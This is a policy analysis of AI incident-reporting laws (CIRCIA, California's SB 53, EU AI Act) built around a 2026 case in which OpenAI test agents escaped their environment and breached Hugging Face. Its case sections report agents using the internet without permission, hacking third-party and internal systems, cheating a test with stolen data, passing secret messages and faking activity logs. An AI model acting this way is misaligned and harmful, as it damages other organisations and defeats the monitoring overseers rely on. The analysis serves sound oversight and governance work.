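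There is some evidence that organisations act on CISA's warnings. The proposed rule cites research by the security company Bitsight, which found that a CISA alert made organisations nearly five times as likely to fix a vulnerability quickly. CISA presumably issues alerts about the most dangerous vulnerabilities, which companies would hurry to fix anyway, so the true effect may be smaller. The Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA: Notice of Proposed Rule Making* lists the agency's ability to turn reports into useful intelligence among the issues Congress may want to examine. Staffing is one reason to doubt that ability, since hundreds of critical posts at the agency were still vacant in September 2026, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

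### One attack, several reports

CIRCIA would join more than three dozen federal requirements to report cyber incidents. Every state, the District of Columbia and several territories also have their own data breach laws. Much of the duplication falls on the 72,000 defence contractors, which make up nearly a quarter of the organisations that CIRCIA would cover and already report to the Pentagon. Another rule would give federal contractors 72 hours to report breaches of sensitive government information, and was close to completion in October 2026 (Starks, 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line*).

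Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a consultancy's account of a panel held by Congress's audit office, describes utilities that may owe reports on one incident to several federal agencies. Each agency has its own deadline and definition of an incident, so a company can't send the same form to all of them. The engineers and lawyers who prepare these reports have to work out which rules apply while the attack is still under way.

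Congress tried to limit duplicate reporting through CIRCIA, which set up a council to harmonise federal requirements. The law also lets an organisation skip the report to CISA if it has already given another agency substantially the same information within a similar timeframe. But the exemption applies only where CISA has signed an agreement with that agency, and CISA cannot cancel other agencies' rules. Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* (2024) complained that the proposal widened reporting without harmonising existing duties. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has since said that "a lot of attention" went into making the final rule fit with other requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CISA expects the exemption to save money overall but could not estimate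 how much.

### When companies report to be safe

Words like "substantial" and "serious" leave an organisation to judge for itself whether it must report. Companies already make a similar judgment under a rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Since December 2023, the SEC has required most listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is "material", meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

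Some companies filed before deciding whether an incident was material. In January 2024 Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise both used the section of the form reserved for material incidents, while stating that the incident had not had a material effect on their operations. Filing early was cautious, since a company that waited and misjudged the incident might face the regulator and angry shareholders. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC's corporation finance division, asked companies to put such disclosures in a different section, because investors could not otherwise tell which incidents were material. He did not ask companies to file less often, because he did not want to discourage voluntary disclosure.

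SEC filings are public and affect share prices, so AI developers who report confidentially to an agency might behave differently from companies that file with the SEC. Some might use a vague definition as a reason not to report. Under the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, whether a deceptive model must be reported depends on several conditions, and a company that does not want to report can dispute any of them.

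### Which costs would grow for AI

Frontier AI laws avoid most of CIRCIA's costs because they apply to a small number of very large companies. Six of the leading developers (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If compliance cost each of them $5 million a year, enough to employ a sizeable team, the total of $30 million would be less than half of what CISA expects industry to spend on CIRCIA in an ordinary year, and trivial compared with what these companies spend on training models.

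The costs could rise quickly if legislators widened the trigger to include near misses. If a developer's monitoring software flagged 10,000 blocked or suspicious actions by its agents in a month, and a person needed ten minutes to assess each one, the assessments would take about 1,670 hours, or the full-time work of ten people. If twenty of those events were reportable and each report took three hours, writing the reports would take only 60 hours. An estimate that counted only completed reports, as CISA's largely does, would leave out more than 95% of the work. A careful developer would do much of this checking without a law, and AI could do some of it, but a legal duty would require records detailed enough to defend each decision not to report.

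Lawyers would add to the cost, particularly where the definition was vague, because a mistaken decision about whether to report could bring a penalty and a candid report could help someone suing the company. They would also slow the report down. A 72-hour deadline is most disruptive in a serious incident, when a developer may have to contain a still-active agent and warn the companies it has affected.

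An agency can also receive more reports than it can use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives the same warning about overly broad definitions as the California report, and adds that being able to receive reports does not replace the capacity to act on them. The Forum's members would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in a narrow duty, but the FAA's experience near Reagan National supports both points. CISA is more optimistic and argues that technology can handle large volumes. On November 9, 2026 it introduced a form for voluntary reports that describes attackers' behaviour in standard terms, which should make it easier to connect related incidents. AI has no equally settled vocabulary for how agents fail.

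The Forum would keep reporting of most near misses and precursors voluntary. That would save money, but companies would decide whether to share the best early warnings. One compromise would be to require reports of a few well-defined near misses, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment, and keep the rest voluntary.

### Would reporting invite lawsuits?

In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, warned that a sweeping requirement would be cumbersome and might not produce useful information, and that reports could lead to lawsuits. A developer that reports an agent's attempt to delete a customer's records creates proof that it knew about the problem. If the agent deletes another company's records a month later, that company's lawyers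 will want to use the report as evidence against the developer.

Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national AI incident database, replied that a well-designed system would reduce this risk. A company in court has to show that it acted reasonably, and Jeanmarie argued that taking part in industry-wide monitoring, learning from others' incidents and making improvements would give it evidence of diligence.

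Jeanmarie's argument holds for a developer that fixes what it finds, but a record of having reported a flaw and left it in place worsens a developer's legal position. That is arguably how liability should work, but developers can't always fix flaws promptly, and some may decide it is safer not to look for them. The risk is greatest for near misses, because nobody outside the company would otherwise learn of them, whereas a death or a large loss may end up in court anyway.

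Thierer and Jeanmarie are closer on scope than on litigation. Thierer suggested focusing on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Jeanmarie would require reports of deaths, disruption to critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and make reporting of near misses and operational failures voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also recommends combining mandatory and voluntary reporting, with a further channel for the public.

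### Ways to reduce the burden

CIRCIA contains a safe harbour that AI legislators could copy. Nobody could sue an organisation merely for submitting a report, and courts could not admit the report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence. Regulators generally could not act against the organisation using information obtained only from its report. The public could not get the report through a freedom of information request either.

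These protections cover only the report. Customers could still sue over the attack itself, and they could demand the findings of a technical investigation the company had carried out for its own purposes, even if it had copied them into its report. The protections are narrower than the immunity for pilots in American aviation, which can also spare them the penalty for the violation.

Even this limited safe harbour has drawbacks. If an AI developer admitted in a report that it had ignored earlier warnings, the agency would have to prove this from other evidence before it could punish the company. People harmed by the system might never see the admission. States would also find it hard to match CIRCIA's protection because they lack Congress's power to bind courts throughout the country. California, for example, probably couldn't stop a Texas court from admitting a report as evidence.

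Arnold and Llerena (2026) suggest another remedy in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Where a rapid report would interfere with containing an incident, the law could require a simple notice at first and a thorough account later. The agency would then have little to pass on during the days when other companies most need a warning. The savings may also be modest, because CISA expects organisations to spend more in total on updates than on first incident reports, even though it expects only half as many updates. The later account needs a deadline, or a company could send the notice and never explain what happened. Existing state AI laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, which is similar to the simple notice without the later account.

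For less urgent events, Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports, which would let a developer describe a quarter's incidents in one document. They would also allow companies to anonymise and combine their reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. This might be the least burdensome way to collect reports of near misses. But an engineer can't tell from a summary that lists "fourteen blocked deletions" whether they had the same cause, and an agency can't question an anonymous company. A quarterly report might also arrive after the developer has replaced the model.

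Letting several authorities accept one report would remove the most obviously wasteful work, but under CIRCIA it would also reduce organisations' protection under the safe harbour, which restricts how regulators can use reports. If another regulator accepts a CIRCIA report in place of its own, the proposed rule allows that regulator to use the report in enforcement. If the organisation reports to the other regulator instead, and that regulator passes the information to CISA, the restriction doesn't apply at all.

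A shared report should be easier to arrange for frontier AI because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. But the states would have to keep their definitions the same. If one state found that the definition missed important incidents and corrected it alone, developers would again have to apply different tests to the same event.

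## California's law and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a critical safety incident. It had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another company. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

The California law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down, while SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A California Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes it as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design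 their own safety practices and disclose the reasoning behind them, and government bodies check what they claim.

### Who must report, and what

The Act (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates.

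Both kinds of developer must report critical safety incidents, but the Act penalises only the large ones. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. NHTSA can seek far more from a carmaker that fails to report crashes.

The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

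| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from that risk |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour | None, but the event must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

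A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

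Oddly, if a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, these thresholds would not require the developer to report the theft until it led to a death or an injury. The Act's whistleblower protections use a broader definition that includes thefts causing only property loss, but that definition does not determine what companies must report.

A developer has 15 days to report after discovering a critical safety incident. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that qualify as critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories require that harm has already happened. If an agent were interfering with a hospital's equipment but had not yet hurt anyone, the deadline would apply only if the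 agent had also deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes.

### What happens to a report

A report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). It must include only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but does not have to. The developer also does not have to identify the cause or state how much people were using the model, so nobody could calculate an incident rate from these reports.

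Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. All these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. That list does not include other AI companies, which might have the same flaw in their systems. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information for the legislature and the governor.

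Large developers use the same portal to send summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The state could learn from these summaries about models that the public has never seen. But Arnold and Llerena point out that when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, a company has a reason to do the assessment badly or skip it.

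New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that the two laws shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of an incident as California's. Developers will therefore have to report sooner, but only on roughly the same narrow set of events.

### Who disclosed what, and when

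In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was the first to make the incident public, disclosing on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. It had detected and stopped the intrusion itself but did not know whose agent was responsible. OpenAI identified the agent as its own on July 21, in a post it updated twice that month (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said its own security team had also noticed the activity. A week later, it added that its models had entered accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more during other tests.

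The July post did not mention earlier signs of trouble, which OpenAI described in an August technical report summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Around the end of May, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by agents, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. It also reported that its agents had broken into some of its internal systems, in activity that began on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

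People at OpenAI saw precursors to the incident, much as the people who reviewed close calls at Reagan National Airport had the evidence and judged it unremarkable. This gives some support to the theory behind incident reporting, which depends on smaller failures coming first. It also suggests a problem with a duty that begins when a company "discovers" a critical safety incident, because discovery can happen at several points.

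If the incident was reportable, the deadline depended on when OpenAI discovered it. If that was June 27, when the alert arrived, the 15 days ended on July 12, before Hugging Face had announced anything. If it was July 21, when OpenAI publicly connected its test to the attack, the company had until August 5. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on June 30 or July 24. New York and Illinois have tightened the deadline, but the choice of starting date matters more. It moves the due date by 24 days, while shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours moves it by 12.

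An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI also notified authorities in the EU, but it decided for itself what to tell American officials.

### Applying the definition

Arnold and Llerena checked the incident against the four categories within weeks of the disclosures. They could rule out three almost immediately, because nobody had died or been injured and the financial damage was limited. The break-in resembled a catastrophic risk in kind, since models that had escaped their developer's restrictions carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But it was far too small to meet the definition, which starts at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

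That leaves the fourth category, which requires no harm but has several conditions that must all hold at once.

The model must have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it possible but unclear that the agents had done this. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information, which looks like deception. On another reading, they had only used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

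An independent report in late August greatly strengthened the case for deception. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A company monitors its agents largely through their logs, so falsifying them is close to the behaviour the law describes. A developer reluctant to report could still question whom the false entries were meant to mislead, and an agent's intentions are hard to prove.

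The deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED took this to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI had designed its test to measure how well models could hack in a closed environment, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, the company had not planned for an attack on a real business. If developers could exclude anything that happened during a test, they would have very little to report about unreleased models, since much of what they do with those models is testing.

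Finally, the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. More capable hacking raises the potential consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI, and a break-in that injured nobody falls far short of mass casualties. On the other hand, OpenAI wrote that the incident implied that capabilities previously seen in tests do apply in real-world settings, which is roughly what it means to demonstrate a risk. But the Act sets no baseline for measuring the increase, so a developer could compare the risk with what it had believed the day before, with the previous model, or with what rivals' models could already do, and reach a different answer each time.

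Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a company often cannot know whether these conditions hold until it has investigated. A report is meant to start the inquiry that determines whether a model deceived anyone and what this implies about future danger. The faked logs, for example, became public more than a month after OpenAI's first disclosure, and only because the company had given outsiders access.

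In July, Arnold and Llerena asked how hard the test environment was to escape, how much time passed between the breach and its detection, and whether OpenAI had seen anything similar beforehand. The August technical report confirmed that OpenAI had. A report under SB 53 could have left this out, because a developer can satisfy the law with a date and a short statement.

Arnold and Llerena would have developers report the events most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. These might be unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or evidence that a safeguard failed. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report but would no longer be necessary. They argue that states can use a wider trigger because the reports are so short, and could keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures.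 Developers would still have to decide which events qualify, though, and "unexpected" is a vague word to put in a law with penalties. Arnold and Llerena would address this by letting an agency refine the definition through rules, so that it could at least add examples as cases came in.

### The state's defence and the legislators' doubts

On August 10, 2026, a California Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the committee that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR and Redwood Research had not yet published their findings about the logs, so the state reached its view without some of the best evidence on the fourth category.

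Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This is sound as a general principle, because large companies constantly face attempted intrusions and CIRCIA's long delay shows how much trouble a broad cyber reporting rule can cause. But it is a weak defence in this case, because OpenAI's models were the attackers. Guidance that three federal agencies published in October 2026 makes the same distinction, separating cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information, from what the agencies call control incidents, in which the AI system is the source (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). California could require reports of control incidents without requiring any more reports about ordinary hackers.

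Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, raised a more basic worry when she told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was no secret that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. If so, legislators wrote a reporting duty that they did not expect to produce reports for some time. That might be reasonable for a law aimed at future disasters, but it makes compliance almost impossible to judge from outside, because developers send nothing whether they have had no critical safety incidents or have concealed some. SB 53 has no equivalent of the monthly statements that NHTSA used to require from companies with nothing to report.

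Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, raised the same concern before the law took effect. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the Act includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That fairly describes what followed, since Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack after Hugging Face and OpenAI had made it public.

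Bonta may not need to show that OpenAI failed to report, because SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. These frameworks must cover the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. A company that violates its framework can face the same $1 million penalty. This requirement could be the stronger part of the law, although each company writes the commitments it must follow.

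Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because the bill offered several ways to trigger the state's involvement. The claim can't be tested, and Wiener was the bill's author and was running for Congress when he made it. Newsom's office replied to such criticism by pointing to SB 53, which a spokesperson said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Act requires a yearly review of its definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not of its definition of a critical safety incident.

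### Proposals to widen the trigger

The most detailed proposals are in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI governance think tank. Most of its seven recommendations address something that went wrong in the Hugging Face case.

One option is to make near misses reportable. The unauthorised internet use in May and the alert on June 27 would both be candidates. OpenAI's staff saw both and carried on testing, but an official who had no test to finish might have been more alarmed by the same facts. The requirement would have helped only if OpenAI had recognised these events as near misses, and the law would need a definition precise enough to exclude routine alerts.

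Kara also wants reporting to cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. SB 53's report form includes a question about internal use, but the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A smaller research model could therefore fall outside it, as could a large model early in its training. The law's harm thresholds also suit released products better than unreleased models, which are less likely to injure anyone because fewer people encounter them.

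The brief proposes that regulators specify what data developers must preserve. SB 53 does not require developers to keep evidence of an incident, while CISA's proposed rule for critical infrastructure would require keeping it for two years. Several state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to keep its internal documents, which suggests they did not want to rely on the company to do so unprompted. Where records are stored also matters when agents can falsify their own logs, because a copy the agents cannot reach is much more useful to an investigator than a complete set they can edit.

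This case most strongly supports the recommendation that independent investigators should examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR and Redwood Research produced valuable findings, but on terms that OpenAI had set. They could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A company's interests are most likely to differ from the public's on these questions, and the NTSB would have treated them as central to investigating a plane crash.

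Kara also recommends making it easier to trace an agent to its developer, trying out safe harbours for early and candid reports, and requiring plans for fixing failures, with checks that companies carry them out and share the lessons. Better tracing would have been useful during the five days when Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but the public did not know whose it was.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of agents' hacks 18 days earlier. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it. It proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training or evaluation. It defined these incidents as behaviour that "could bypass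 a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that had pressed for stronger laws, found OpenAI's account of its past support "a little funny" but welcomed the specific request. He wrote that policymakers still find it surprising that a model can be dangerous before its release, so it helps to hear it from a developer. The proposed definition has advantages over the current one because it requires neither deception nor a judgment about catastrophe, and the word "could" means it covers some near misses. Its main weakness is the requirement that a third party be involved. It would not cover a model that disabled its developer's monitoring without touching anyone else's systems, though many safety researchers would consider that among the most important events to hear about.

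The voluntary October guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA goes further. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the measures its operator uses to keep it within its task and under human supervision. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. If an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, that is a different kind of event. A control near miss stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The guidance also recommends that developers keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

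The three definitions would treat the events at OpenAI quite differently:

| Event | SB 53 | OpenAI's proposal | Federal guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents use the internet without permission, around late May | Probably not reportable | Reportable only if it could have compromised another company's data | Control incident or near miss |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to the state | Reportable | Control incident |
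| Agents break into OpenAI's own systems, from July 19 | Unclear, because it depends on deception and catastrophic risk | Probably not reportable | Control incident |

The federal definition fits these events best. People can still disagree about what counts as "significant", but a developer can usually tell whether an agent crossed a boundary without first deciding what the agent intended or whether the event made a catastrophe more likely.

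### What has changed since

California had not widened its definition by the end of November 2026. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. In September, Newsom signed two related laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. These laws may eventually make companies' claims easier to check, but they do not address which incidents developers must report.

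In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, Newsom separately gave state agencies two months to recommend changes to the law. One change was to expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", so that it would cover those that large developers had recently reported. He also asked about placing independent verifiers inside the companies and requiring a tested "kill switch" for frontier models.

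The resulting recommendations appeared on November 18. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists broader incident reporting alongside much heavier measures, including state power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. None of these would be binding unless the legislature passed them. Packaging them together may make the reporting change harder to pass, since a company that could accept broader reporting might fight the shutdown power. The announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. Fischer and Presta, writing twelve days later, found that no such escape had clearly met the reporting threshold in the state laws.

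In October, a new White House task force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process. Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. SB 53 could give federal standards some force. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer may then choose to comply with that instead, and would violate state law if it failed to do so. Cal OES could perhaps designate the October guidance, but a company would have little reason to volunteer for a broader duty than the one it already has.

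No critical safety incident report filed under SB 53 has become public, though under the law's confidentiality rules one could exist without outsiders knowing. The first yearly summary from Cal OES, due in 2027, should at least show whether the office has reviewed any, but it may not show much more. Only a handful of companies train models this large, so if one or two of them have filed a report, Cal OES could hide their identities only by leaving out most of what another developer would want to know.

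## The European Union's reporting duties

OpenAI notified one regulator of the Hugging Face attack under an AI law, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. That regulator was the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable AI models. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

The EU's AI Act imposes two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or helps run a power grid. Article 55 covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly what American state laws call frontier models.

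| | Article 73 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Who reports | The provider, usually the system's developer | The model's developer |
| Who receives the report | Usually the authority in the country where the incident occurred | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline in the Act | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay" |

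The official text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page gives a provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

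Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A near miss produces none of these outcomes, so neither duty covers it on the plain wording of the Act.

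### Which duties apply now

The EU changed the Act's timetable through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to start that August. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry.

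The reporting duty kept its original date because it belongs to a different chapter of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists Article 73 as applying from August 2, 2026, even to AI built into products.

The delayed chapter contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on under Article 73 until those rules apply. The chapter also requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to tell the provider about serious incidents. A company that sells recruitment software may therefore have to report incidents that employers using the software do not yet have to tell it about.

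The reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2, 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Hugging Face attack happened in July 2026, when the duty applied but the AI Office could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

### How the Commission reads the vague terms

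The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), on September 26 and invited comments until November 7. The law firm DLA Piper, in *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025), notes that businesses had widely criticised the definition's terms as confusing. The draft is meant to make them usable, though only for high-risk systems.

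The Commission reads indirect causation broadly. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on that reading to choose the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly harmed the patient, even though the doctor made the decision. But the draft excludes harm caused by users' unexpected errors, and covers misuse only if the provider could reasonably have foreseen it. The provider is the first to judge whether the system or its user was at fault.

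A provider must report once it has established a causal link or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. Under the draft, a link appears to be reasonably likely if the harm would probably not have happened without the malfunction. That is a demanding test for an early warning system, because if every provider waited until a link was more likely than not, authorities would miss many weaker cases of the kind that drug regulators use to find signals. Article 73 uses a lower standard for deaths, which a provider must report as soon as it suspects a link.

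The draft also gives some content to "serious":

| Type of harm | How the draft reads it |
|---|---|
| Health | Includes hospitalisation, temporary loss of a bodily function, and psychological illness that impairs daily life |
| Infrastructure | The disruption must be irreversible, for example because patient records are lost and nobody can reconstruct them |
| Property | The damage must make the property unusable for its purpose, and should exceed 5% of the purchase price |
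| Fundamental rights | The breach must interfere significantly with rights in the EU Charter, on a large scale |

Irreversibility is a strict requirement, and a two-day blackout might not meet it if engineers fully restored the grid, although any resulting deaths would be reportable separately. Since a company may not know within two days whether the damage is permanent, the Commission wants an initial report in doubtful cases.

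The Commission's reading of fundamental rights narrows the law the most. Article 3(49) does not require a breach of rights to be serious or widespread. The Commission adds both conditions, reasoning that the duty covers only serious incidents and that authorities would otherwise receive many reports needing no action. The OECD's otherwise very similar definition of a serious AI incident specifies a "serious" violation of human rights. The Commission's conditions are sensible, but a court could decide that the Act's wording doesn't support them.

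### A refused loan

In one of the draft's examples, a credit-scoring system wrongly marks an applicant as unreliable, and the lender refuses the loan because of the score. The Commission lists this as indirect causation, but it is harder to classify than it looks.

The wrong score is a malfunction, since the draft lists misclassifications as an example. It also caused the refusal, because a correct score would probably have got the applicant the loan. But the refusal must also amount to one of the four outcomes. Nobody was injured, infrastructure kept running, and being refused a loan does not damage property. That leaves fundamental rights, and a single mistaken refusal is not a large-scale interference with them, so the provider would probably not have to report it.

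If the system gave low scores to everyone from certain neighbourhoods, the case would closely match one that the Commission names as reportable. But each refusal would look the same as before, and neither the applicant nor the loan officer could tell which kind of error had occurred. Someone would have to compare scores across neighbourhoods to find out. The 15 days start only when the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that never makes the comparison may never have anything to report. The draft also does not specify how many refusals make a "large scale".

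To reduce duplication, lenders and other providers that already report incidents under equivalent EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. The same applies to medical devices, so if an AI diagnostic tool contributes to a patient's death, the report goes to the device regulator under separate rules. Article 73 does not cover AI components in cars and aircraft at all.

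These exceptions reduce paperwork, but they also spread reports of similar AI failures across several authorities. A company that makes AI-controlled machinery, lifts or toys may still have to report the same incident under two laws. The Commission left the details for later.

### What the Code of Practice adds for general-purpose models

The Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems and doesn't adapt the definition for models. Under the Act, a model is a component, essentially the trained weights, and a system is the product that someone builds with it. In its draft guidance, the Commission acknowledges this gap and refers developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts following it as a way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025.

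*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, describes the Code's terms and the Commission's reporting template. The Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines. Three match those for high-risk systems: two days for irreversible disruption of infrastructure, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The Code also adds a category that Article 3(49) lacks, a serious cybersecurity breach, which a developer must report within five days. The developer must then send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

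The contents go well beyond the date and short statement that California requires. The first report must cover, as far as the developer knows:

- when the incident happened, who suffered harm and what the harm was
- which model was involved, the evidence of its involvement, and the chain of events
- what the developer has done, and what it recommends that authorities do

The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. Developers must keep the records for at least five years. Engineers at other companies could learn from a report like this if someone shared it with them.

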